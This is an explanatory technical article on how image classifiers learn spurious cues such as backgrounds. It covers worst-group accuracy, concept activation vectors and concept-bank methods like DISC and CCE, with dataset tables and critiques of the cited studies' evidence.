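# Selecting a spurious concept from a concept bank and retraining around it

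## Spurious correlations, visual concepts and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier, usually a neural network, assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples and can use anything in them that helps predict the label. If most of the cat photographs in a training set come from bedrooms, a bed predicts "cat" quite well, and the network may label a dog on a bed as a cat or miss a cat on a desk. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce DISC, a method that identifies such a misleading cue by name and then trains the network not to rely on it.

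DISC belongs to a small family of methods with three steps. Researchers first build a concept bank, which is a library of named visual concepts such as "bed", "stripes" and "bamboo". They then score how much each concept contributes to the classifier's errors or instability, and flag those that contribute most. Finally, they retrain the classifier so that the flagged concepts no longer predict the class. In the cat example, DISC flags "bed" and blends pictures of beds into the training photographs of dogs, so that beds appear with both animals.

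Concept banks are attractive mainly because their concepts have names. A flagged concept also applies to a whole class, whereas a heat map, the more familiar kind of explanation, marks the region of one image that contributed most to one prediction. If that region is a rumpled white pillow, the map doesn't show whether the network responded to the whiteness, the wrinkles or the pillow.

### Definitions

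A **spurious correlation** is a link between an attribute and a class that holds in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. A **core concept** is part of the class itself, as whiskers are for cats. Wu and colleagues explain the distinction causally: a bed does not make a picture one of a cat, and the two appear together only because of how people collected the data. In practice, they use a looser definition, which counts an attribute as spurious if its presence correlates with the label in some parts of the data but not in others. The two definitions can disagree. If every dog in a dataset wore a collar, the looser definition would not count the collar as spurious, even though it is not part of a dog.

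Ordinary training is **empirical risk minimisation**, or ERM. Given $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the network $f_\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta)$ as small as possible, where the loss $\ell$ measures the error on a single image:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1),\, y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n)}{n}$$

Average accuracy weights every image equally, so a cue that fails on one image in twenty lowers it very little. To see the failures, researchers sort the images into **groups**, each made up of all images that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, such as dogs on beds. **Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

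The standard test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The last column below gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

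| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 100% |

This classifier gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (3,498 + 1,057), or 95%, without any information about birds, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

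The test set splits each type of bird equally between the backgrounds, so a model that classifies by background alone would get 50% of the images right. Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, which brings the figure back to 95%. Because nearly all birds in the training set appear on their usual background, a high average computed this way is weak evidence that a model recognises birds.

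A network can have high average accuracy and still misclassify most images in one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the Waterbirds data. After a single pass over the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and its average accuracy on test images rose to 97.3%. Its accuracy on the worst group was still only 60.0%, because it had fitted the exceptions in the training data without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably.

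### Why ordinary training favours the background

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, work out a simplified case in which the pull of the background has an exact size. Each image consists of a core part $x_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious part $x_{\text{spu}}$. The core part determines the label up to some noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$:

$$y = \beta^\top x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}$$

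The spurious part is a noisy copy of the label, $x_{\text{spu}} = \pm\gamma y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$, with noise variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The sign is positive with probability $p$ (a waterbird on water) and negative otherwise (a waterbird on land). Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors of length one. A linear model that minimises average squared error then puts weight $(1-z)\beta$ on the core part and $z\gamma$ on the spurious part, where

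$$z = \frac{2p-1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \eta_{\text{spu}}^2 \,/\, \eta_{\text{core}}^2$$

If the backgrounds are balanced, $p$ is one half, $z$ is zero and the model gives them no weight. If $p$ is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and the background is a much cleaner signal than the bird, $z$ is about 0.9, so the core part has a tenth of its proper weight. For an image with the wrong background, the expected output is $(1-2z)$ times what it should be. At $z = 0.9$ that factor is −0.8, so the model typically picks the wrong class.

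The factor turns negative once $z$ exceeds one half, which for a very clean background signal happens at $p = 3/4$. In this model, an imbalance of just over three to one therefore makes the rare group fail. A deep network learns its own features, so we shouldn't expect exactly the same threshold there. But the formula does show that it matters how lopsided the data are and how much easier the background is to read than the object.

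### Concept activation vectors, mixup, Group DRO and concept bottlenecks

The methods in this family rely on four older techniques.

A **concept activation vector** (CAV) represents a concept such as "bed" as a direction in an image network's feature space. The network's encoder converts each image into $d$ numbers called features, so each image is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A last linear layer then converts the features into a score for each class. To find the direction for "bed", one runs images with and without beds through the encoder and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of points. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane (a line if $d = 2$, a plane if $d = 3$), and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the images with beds.

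Moving a point along the CAV for "bed" makes its features more bed-like, and the dot product of an image's features with the CAV measures how bed-like they already are. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the technique, which lets a user specify a concept after training from only a set of examples. The last layer's weights for "cat" lie in the same space as the CAV for "bed", so the two can be compared. If they point the same way, making the features more bed-like raises the score for "cat". DISC's concept sensitivity score builds on this kind of comparison and measures how much the result varies across the training data.

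**Mixup** is a way of making extra training images. It takes two images with their labels and blends both in the same proportion:

$$x' = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y' = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

*mixup* (2017) trains on blends of two images and their labels. With $\lambda = 0.7$, for example, each pixel in a blend of a cat and a dog is weighted 70% towards the cat image, and the label is 70% cat and 30% dog. Each $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, $\lambda$ approaches 0 or 1, so the blends become the original images and training reverts to ERM. *mixup* argues for blending on the grounds that ERM checks the network's behaviour only at the training images, whereas blends also cover the space between them. DISC's concept mixing blends in a concept image but leaves the label unchanged.

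**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) goes straight for the worst group. Where ERM minimises the average loss over all images, Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ stands for the training images of group $g$. The method needs a group label for every training image, though not for test images. It also needs strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A network with no training error in any group already satisfies both objectives, so switching from one to the other changes little. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group with default settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights,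 Group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

Group labels take a lot of work to collect, since somebody has to know the spurious attribute in advance and mark it on each image, but they need not be perfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the true spurious attribute, gender, and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over these 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups. This is encouraging for any method that estimates groups from concepts, because such estimates will be rough.

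A **concept bottleneck model** (CBM) builds the concepts into the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes it as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ scores the image for each named concept ("bone spurs" in a knee X-ray) and $f$ predicts the outcome ("arthritis severity") from those scores alone. In the paper's experiments, task error was comparable to that of standard networks. A doctor can inspect the scores and correct a wrong one.

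A CBM can still learn shortcuts. If "beach" is among its concepts and predicts "waterbird", the model can rely on it as any other network could, though the reliance is easier to see. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, use this visibility in a method called CBDebug, in which a person marks the concepts to remove. They apply it to PIP-Net, whose concepts are characteristic patches of training images, and to Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words or phrases scored with CAVs or with CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

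### The test sets

Results on **MetaShift** are hard to compare across papers because researchers have built different tests from the same idea. The original *MetaShift* (2022) is a collection of 12,868 sets of natural images from 410 classes, sorted by context. Wu and colleagues use cats and dogs that never share a context in training: 231 cats with sofas and 380 with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 with bikes. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves, so there are only two test groups, and the spurious cues are absent rather than reversed.

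Enouen and Galhotra also use the name MetaShift for a cat-versus-dog classification task, but their version takes its photos from COCO instead of Visual Genome, has 2,738 training images and uses indoor versus outdoor scenes as the spurious attribute. Scores on the two versions therefore cannot be compared. Scores on DISC's version also call for some caution because its test groups are small. Classifying one more cat image correctly raises its group's accuracy by half a percentage point.

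FMoW consists of satellite images in 62 categories of buildings and land use, such as stadiums, dams and shopping malls. It has no list of spurious attributes. Its groups are regions of the world, so worst-group accuracy means accuracy in the region where the model does worst. The number of training images varies greatly by region, and Africa and Oceania together supply about 4% of them.

| Region | Training | Validation | Test |
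|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34,816 | 7,732 | 5,858 |
| Asia | 17,809 | 4,121 | 4,963 |
| Americas | 20,973 | 6,562 | 8,024 |
| Africa | 1,582 | 803 | 2,593 |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 693 | 666 |

**CelebA** asks whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Zheng and colleagues list the groups as follows. (For Waterbirds they print 2,225 test images in each landbird group where Wu and colleagues have 2,255, probably a slip.)

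| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The imbalance differs from that of Waterbirds. Gender alone predicts hair color poorly, since a classifier that called all women blond and all men not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images. But the narrower rule that men are not blond holds for 98% of the men. Relying on it therefore mainly lowers accuracy on one group, blond men. The test set has 180 of them, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

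**ISIC**, an archive of skin-lesion photographs, is the hardest of these tests. The task is to tell melanoma from benign lesions, and it needs a different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so a perfect ranking gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%.

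Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, had good reason to suspect shortcuts in these data. In earlier work, Bissoto and others had hidden the lesion behind a black box covering at least 70% of each image, and a network trained on the rest still scored 71.1%, compared with 86.3% on intact images. When the researchers also replaced the background with an average one in the 2020 study, the score fell to 59.8%. To look for possible sources of the shortcuts, they labelled 2,594 ISIC images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and skin patches.

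In the natural data, each artefact was only modestly correlated with malignancy, so Bissoto and colleagues built trap sets, five splits of the data that strengthen the correlations in training and reverse them in testing. For example, if rulers accompany melanomas in a training split, they accompany benign lesions in the matching test split. A model that relies on rulers will rank benign lesions above melanomas and score below 50%. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 44.7% on the trap tests but 72.2% in the same experiment on dermoscopic images from a separate teaching atlas. A network with useful lesion features can therefore score around 50% on the trap tests because a reversed cue cancels them out.

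Wu and colleagues, and later Enouen and Galhotra, test on splits of this kind. These trap sets probably overstate how well methods that depend on a library of named concepts work, because the cues that people can name are strong by design. Given the modest natural correlations, Bissoto and colleagues thought the real culprits were more likely to be subtle, such as equipment differences that a network can detect but people cannot see. No concept library will contain a cue that nobody can name.

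Neither team reports worst-group accuracy for ISIC. Seven artefacts, each present or absent, make 128 combinations, or 256 groups across the two classes. DISC's training splits hold 1,826 images, about seven per group. The usual metric is AUROC averaged over the splits.

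## How a concept bank is built

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept as having a human-readable part, usually a set of example images, and a representation inside the network, here a CAV. Researchers can reuse the images with any network, but they have to fit a new CAV for each network because networks arrange their features differently. To build a bank, they choose concept names, collect images for each, fit the CAVs in the model under study, discard those that fit badly, and keep only the concepts that could matter for the task.

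### Choosing the names

DISC's forerunner, Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations (CCE), explains an image's misclassification by the concepts one would have to add or remove to correct the prediction. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) uses CCE with a bank of 170 concepts, which cover objects ("mirror"), settings ("street"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). Many come from BRODEN, a collection of images labelled with visual concepts.

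DISC's bank has 224 names in six categories and includes nearly all of CCE's. Most of the additions are textures such as "waffled" and "crosshatched". The rest include seven outdoor words: bamboo, beach, forest, harbor, lake, river and sea. They closely match the backgrounds in Waterbirds, whether or not Wu and colleagues chose them with that test in mind.

| Category | Names | Examples | Where DISC uses it |
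|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5 | blueness, whiteness | All four datasets |
| Texture | 53 | stripes, wrinkled, freckled | All four datasets |
| Nature | 27 | bamboo, lake, snow | MetaShift, Waterbirds, FMoW |
| City | 13 | fence, manhole, streets | MetaShift, FMoW |
| Household | 53 | bed, sofa, toilet | MetaShift |
| Others | 84 | cat, beak, hair, clock | MetaShift |

Some names appear in more than one category ("ground" is in three), and a few are in odd ones, such as "muzzle" under Nature.

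Concept DRO, described by Yang, Liu and colleagues in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (2024), doesn't use a general concept bank. Instead, the user names the suspected attribute and supplies images of its values. For Waterbirds, that means one set of land pictures and one set of water pictures. The method fits a CAV that points from water to land, uses it to predict the background of every training image, and then runs Group DRO on the predicted groups. It needs far fewer concepts than DISC, but the user has to suspect the right attribute beforehand.

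DISC's bank has many words for scenery and few for birds. Enouen and Galhotra encountered this imbalance when they built the banks for CBDebug. They cite a plot from *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) in which none of DISC's concepts separates waterbirds from landbirds well.

DISC can still classify despite that gap, because its network uses its own features. But if a concept bottleneck model has learned only background concepts and a user removes them all, it has no concepts left to classify from.

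Enouen and Galhotra therefore added core concepts for each task:

- For Waterbirds, they took 312 attributes from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and turned them into phrases such as "hooked seabird beak" and "olive crown".
- For skin lesions, they used eight dermatological terms, including "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks".
- For cats and dogs and for hair colour, they asked the language model GPT-4o to list important visual features of each class. The resulting lists have 26 and 16 phrases.

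Some of the model's suggestions look doubtful, such as "neutral face" for telling cats from dogs. Enouen and Galhotra also pruned the banks by hand, for example removing "cat" and "dog" from DISC's names for the MetaShift task and background concepts from the new lists. The bank therefore reflects some judgements about what belongs to a class before anyone scores a concept.

Choi and colleagues also tried learning concept vectors directly from the data, choosing those that best predict the class. This requires no word list, but someone then has to work out what each vector represents.

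### Photographs or generated images

Photographs labelled for one concept usually show other things too. Wu and colleagues noticed that BRODEN's "tree" pictures often contain people, such as hikers. A CAV fitted to these pictures may partly represent people.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a tree adds the vector $u_{\text{tree}}$ to an image's features and a person adds $u_{\text{person}}$. Suppose also that a share $p$ of the tree pictures and a share $q$ of the negative pictures (those without trees) contain a person. The simplest way to get a CAV is to subtract the average features of the negatives from those of the tree pictures, which gives

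$$v_{\text{tree}} = u_{\text{tree}} + (p-q)\,u_{\text{person}}$$

If 60% of the tree pictures and 10% of the negatives contain people, the "tree" vector includes half of the "person" vector. A network that relies on people would then seem to rely on trees. The "person" part disappears if people are equally common in both sets, so choosing the negatives matters as much as choosing the tree pictures. CCE and DISC fit their CAVs with a different classifier, which can pick up the same kind of difference.

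Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 200 images for each name instead of using photographs. They used just the name or its plural as the prompt. To extend the bank with their released code, a user only has to add a name to a file and run a script.

Wu and colleagues report that the generated "tree" images are much less likely to contain people. They also argue that a generator trained on a very large dataset is less likely to have severe spurious correlations for simple concepts. Their evidence is thin, because they show sample images but don't count how often people appear in either set. Even in a very large dataset, most beds can be in bedrooms with pillows on them. They list the generator's biases as a limitation. One-word prompts are another weakness, because "palm", "coach" and "mouse" each have more than one meaning.

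Better evidence comes from an experiment on Concept DRO, in which Yang and colleagues varied how closely the concept images matched the dataset. Each run used 50 images for the concept and 50 for its opposite. For Waterbirds, the closest prompts were presumably those of the main experiment, which asked for photos of bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake. (The paper prints the vaguest prompt twice, apparently by mistake.)

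| Source of concept images | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Generated, closely matched prompt | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Generated, looser prompt ("waterbird habitat", "female celebrity") | 80.1% | 87.2% |
| Generated, general prompt ("water background", "female person") | 53.1% | 75.6% |

With well-chosen prompts, generated images did about as well as real ones. On Waterbirds, however, Concept DRO with the general prompt "a photo of a land background" did worse than ordinary training, which reached 62.6%. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that users need not curate concept sets meticulously therefore seems too strong, since a user who had not looked closely at the data might type that prompt.

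The number of images mattered less. With only four images, two of land and two of water, Concept DRO still beat GEORGE, which finds groups by clustering and scored 76.2% on Waterbirds. With 40 images, it was competitive with methods that use group labels for validation. Yang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the network has already learned features that represent the background, so a few examples are enough to find the direction.

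### Fitting the vectors and discarding bad ones

CCE and DISC both fit each CAV with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two sets of points. Let $g(x_i)$ be the network's features for image $x_i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. A standard SVM solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(w\cdot g(x_i)+b)\big)$$

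The first term favours a wide gap, the second penalises images that fall inside it or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. The CAV points in the direction of $w$.

Abid and colleagues used 100 images with each concept and 100 without, and took the features from the last layer before the classifier in a ResNet-18. They scaled each CAV by the largest amount of the concept seen in the images, so that adding one unit of "redness" adds as much redness as the reddest image had. Wu and colleagues used 150 images with each concept and 150 without, and drew the images without it at random from those for the other concepts in the bank.

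A ResNet-18 has 512 features at this layer and a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so there are more features than images. A hyperplane can then almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the images were divided between them at random. A good fit on the training images is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept, and the classifier has to be tested on held-out images.

Abid and colleagues did this and kept concepts with an accuracy of at least 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Only "mouse" (0.68) and "awning" (0.66) failed, which left 168 concepts. "Cat" and "polka dots" scored 1.00, and "tree" and "water" 0.98. "Bed" (0.77), "sofa" (0.78) and "bench" (0.72) scored much lower, although they are three of the four spurious objects in DISC's version of MetaShift. The filter is lenient, since a classifier with an accuracy of 0.77 gets almost one image in four wrong.

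Even a high score shows only that the CAV recognises other images like the ones used to train it. A generated picture of a bed may contain little besides the bed, while a photo of a cat may include only the corner of a bed.

DISC has a filter modelled on CCE's, but it has to recompute the CAVs in every pass over the data, because it scores the concepts again each time and the encoder changes during training. CCE examines a trained network, so it needs only one set of CAVs. Wu and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation of DISC.

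Specialised concepts need a small number of their own images. For a classifier of skin conditions, Abid and colleagues added eight concepts and learned seven of them from 25 pairs of images each. They used software to make blurred, brightened and otherwise altered copies of skin photographs, and made "zoom" images by cropping the height and width to a quarter. An altered copy differs from its original in only one respect, so in the simple model above $p$ equals $q$ for everything else in the picture.

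Their "dark skin type" concept doesn't have this advantage. Its positive images show the darkest skin types, and its negative images show the lightest. The two sets therefore show different patients and could differ in other ways, such as the lighting or the mix of diseases.

### Narrowing the bank to the task

Wu and colleagues choose concept categories for each dataset, because some concepts make no sense for some tasks. Blending a sofa into a satellite image, for example, would produce an unrealistic picture, and computing a CAV for sofas would waste time. This selection leaves 58 candidate concepts for skin lesions (colours and textures only), 85 for Waterbirds, 93 for FMoW and the whole bank for MetaShift.

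They say that this takes little labour because the user picks whole categories rather than single concepts. That is fair, since six yes-or-no decisions per dataset are far less work than labelling thousands of images. However, Enouen and Galhotra object that the selection requires knowledge of the classification task.

Wu and colleagues' general rule is to include categories of objects that appear in the dataset, but their selection for Waterbirds leaves out Others, the category that contains "bird", "beak" and "leg". Nearly all the remaining concepts that name things describe scenery. DISC could still flag a colour or texture that belongs to the birds, but it can't flag a beak. The choice of categories therefore partly separates spurious concepts from core ones in advance. MetaShift is a fairer test because its candidates include "cat" and "dog" themselves.

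For skin lesions, the selection may have removed a useful concept, "hair", which is in Others. Hair is one of the seven artefacts in the trap sets and the only one that DISC's bank lists by name. Pictures generated from the word "hair" would probably show heads of hair, so they might not have helped. Still, a user who knew the data would have wanted a concept for hairs on skin, like the one Abid and colleagues built from ten pairs of ISIC images.

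Enouen and Galhotra kept every category for their other datasets, but they too used only textures for ISIC. Wu and colleagues accept that users need to know the context of their data, and suggest that image recognition models could choose the categories automatically. Such a model would detect the birds as easily as the bamboo, so somebody would still have to decide which concepts belong to the class. In practice, DISC users need to know roughly what the images contain, while Concept DRO users need to know which attribute is spurious.

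### How reliable the vectors are

A CAV depends on the negative images as well as on those that show the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much it changes from one random draw of negatives to the next. They kept the concept images fixed and let the number of negatives, $N$, grow. Under mild conditions, the fitted vector $\beta_N$ approaches a limit $\beta_\infty$, and

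$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \;\xrightarrow{D}\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The error is roughly normal, with a variance that falls as $1/N$. This has been proved for logistic regression, with similar results for SVMs. Experiments on images, text and tabular data showed the same pattern.

The random variation can change whether a concept appears to influence a class. The TCAV score, a common measure of that influence, is the share of the class's images for which moving the features along the CAV raises the class score. A value of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

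DISC could reduce this variation by using more negatives from its bank. It uses 150 per concept, although the bank holds more than 44,000 images of other concepts. With 1,500 negatives, the variance should fall to roughly a tenth, but refitting the CAVs would take more computation each time.

A CAV trained with more negatives is stable but can still be wrong. If the tree pictures contain people and the negatives don't, a larger sample only gives a more precise mixture of trees and people. What the CAV converges to also depends on where the negatives come from. DISC compares trees with a random mix of textures, furniture and other objects, so its "tree" vector may largely represent "outdoors" or "greenery". Wu and colleagues suggest using similar images, such as grass and flowers, as negatives, but didn't do so in their experiments. Concept DRO compares land with water, which is much closer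 to the distinction it needs.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that the choice of negatives could substantially change what a CAV meant in a melanoma classifier. They also studied overlap between concepts, which they call entanglement. The CAV for one concept, $v_1$, is entangled with a second concept if it gives higher scores to images that show the second concept than to images that don't:

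$$a_2^{+}\cdot v_1 > a_2^{-}\cdot v_1$$

Here $a_2^{+}$ and $a_2^{-}$ are the features of images with and without the second concept. If a "striped" vector also responds to red, a test for reliance on stripes will partly measure reliance on red. In the melanoma classifier, entangled concepts made the explanations impossible to interpret.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) also lists it as a weakness of CAVs that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts. Abid and colleagues saw something similar in their skin experiment, where CCE sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan". They think these vectors resembled skin textures that the bank had no name for, and they advise users to ignore such suggestions. A person reading the list can do that, but DISC chooses its concept images automatically. Overlap can also help when the true concept is missing from the bank, because a similar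 one may be flagged instead.

Nicolson and colleagues also showed that CAVs for the same concept in two layers of a network generally affect the output differently. CCE, DISC and Concept DRO all take their features from just before the final classifier. This is sensible because the class scores depend directly on those features, but a concept that seems unimportant there may matter in an earlier layer.

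A CAV can depend on position, so that it represents stripes on the left of an image rather than stripes in general. This is probably a smaller problem for CCE and DISC, because the networks they use average their features over the whole image before the final layer.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers, checking how they vary with position, and comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense. It is easy to compare a whole bank by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs. "Sea" should be close to "water", for example, and if it is just as close to "leather", one of the vectors probably represents something other than the concept it is named after.

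## Scoring concepts on misclassified images

CCE takes one image that a network has misclassified and finds a short list of concepts whose addition or removal would correct the prediction. For a zebra labelled as an African hunting dog, the list might be more "stripes" and fewer "polka dots". The method requires the network, a concept bank and the correct label, but not the training data. Abid and colleagues report that each image takes less than 0.3 seconds on a single CPU.

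### How CCE finds a correction

CCE edits the image's features and leaves the pixels alone. Let $b$ be the part of the network that produces the features, and $t$ the part that turns them into class scores. CCE adds a weighted sum of concept vectors to the features $b(x)$, passes the result through $t$, and looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i^{\min} \le w_i \le w_i^{\max}$$

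The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. It falls as the edited prediction approaches the right answer. The other two terms penalise large weights. The L1 penalty, with $\alpha = 0.1$, sets most weights to exactly zero, which keeps the list of concepts short. The L2 penalty is weaker, with $\beta = 0.01$.

The remaining weights are the concept scores. A large positive score means adding the concept would help the network recognise the correct class, and a large negative score means removing it would help.

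Each $\tilde c_i$ is the concept's unit-length CAV $c_i$ multiplied by $d_i^{\max}$, the largest distance between the concept's hyperplane and any image used to fit it. This scaling makes the scores of different concepts comparable.

In Abid and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, $t$ is a single linear layer. If $a_k$ stands for its weights for class $k$, then adding concept $i$ changes the lead of the correct class over class $k$ by

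$$w_i\, d_i^{\max}\; c_i \cdot (a_y - a_k)$$

A concept scores highly if its vector points towards the correct class and away from the competing classes. The optimization problem is also convex in this case, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Ignoring the small L2 term, a concept's weight stays at zero unless moving it slightly away from zero lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of more than 0.1 per unit.

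CCE solves the problem by projected gradient descent on the concept weights, keeping the network's parameters fixed. In each round, it computes the prediction from the edited features, takes a gradient step on the weights, and moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit. It repeats this until the weights converge.

### Why the weights have limits

Let $m_i = c_i \cdot b(x) + \phi_i$ be the image's signed distance from the concept's hyperplane, where $\phi_i$ is the intercept. The concept's classifier counts the concept as present if $m_i$ is positive. With the default settings, the upper limit is

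$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > 0 \\ (d_i^{\max} - m_i)/d_i^{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line forbids adding a concept that the image already contains. The second stops the edited features from showing more of the concept than its strongest example. The lower limit works the same way in reverse, so CCE can't remove an absent concept. (The paper divides the lower limit by $d_i^{\min}$, the most negative distance, which would make it positive. The derivation gives $d_i^{\max}$ there too.)

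Abid and colleagues show why this matters with a network whose training dogs were all either in water (50 images) or with a bed (50 images). Suppose it fails to recognise a dog standing in water. In a linear layer the effect of a concept never levels off, so adding more "water" would still raise the score for "dog". A simpler version of CCE, which adds each concept separately and measures the change in probability, lists both "water" and "bed" for this image. But lack of water can't explain the mistake, because the dog is already in it. With the limits in place, the score for "water" drops, as does the score for "bed" when the picture contains a bed. They give only a few example pictures and don't count how often the limits help.

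The limits also make CCE depend on the concept classifiers, since each classifier fixes the sign of its concept's score before the search begins. The classifier for "bed" is rather inaccurate, and if it wrongly detects a bed in a picture, CCE can't list a missing bed as the reason for the error. A tolerance setting, $\kappa_i$, can let borderline concepts have scores of either sign, but it was zero in most of the experiments.

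### The planted-correlation test

To test CCE against known answers, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks, each with a different planted correlation. The photographs came from an early version of MetaShift and showed cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. For each network, one class appeared only with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. Each network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained its last layer on 750 images.

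The networks learned the planted cues. Averaged over the 20 scenarios, accuracy on the affected class was 82% with the planted concept in the picture and 50% without it. For dogs and snow, accuracy fell from 76% to 12%.

The researchers then ran CCE on 50 misclassified images per scenario, all showing the affected class without the planted concept, and checked whether that concept scored in the top three. They also ran CCE on the same images with a control network trained on animals in random contexts.

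| Method | Planted concept in top three | Median rank, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on the control network | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Slope of the class score along the CAV | 0.3% | 76.5 |

CCE clearly finds planted cues, but the table is weaker evidence that optimising all the concepts together helps. The full version beat the one-at-a-time version in six scenarios, lost in seven and tied in seven. Most of its lead in average score comes from the network trained on dogs with chairs, where it scored 98% and the one-at-a-time version scored 36%. Without that scenario, both versions average 94%.

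The comparison with CoCoX, an earlier method for concept-based counterfactuals, also needs some caution. CoCoX's public repository didn't include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version and changed parts of it. The slope, in the last row, did worse than chance, which is odd because it differs from the one-at-a-time test mainly in step size and scaling. Abid and colleagues say the slope isn't meant for explaining individual images.

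The control figure should probably be 7%, the average of the paper's results for the individual scenarios. Nearly all of that average comes from "water" for birds (66%) and "horse" for dogs (50%). The control network had no planted correlation, but birds often appear near water, so the network may have learned that natural correlation.

### Weaker correlations, batches and missing concepts

A cue that appears in every image of a class is an extreme case. When Abid and colleagues varied the share of images with the planted concept, CCE still identified it in most scenarios when the share was about 20% or higher.

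CCE also has a version that explains a batch of errors together. It searches for one set of weights that minimises the average cross-entropy over the batch, and it averages the limits too. This version ranked the planted concept among the main causes of the errors. However, averaging loosens the limits. If half the pictures contain water, the average upper limit for "water" is above zero, so the method can add water to pictures that already have it.

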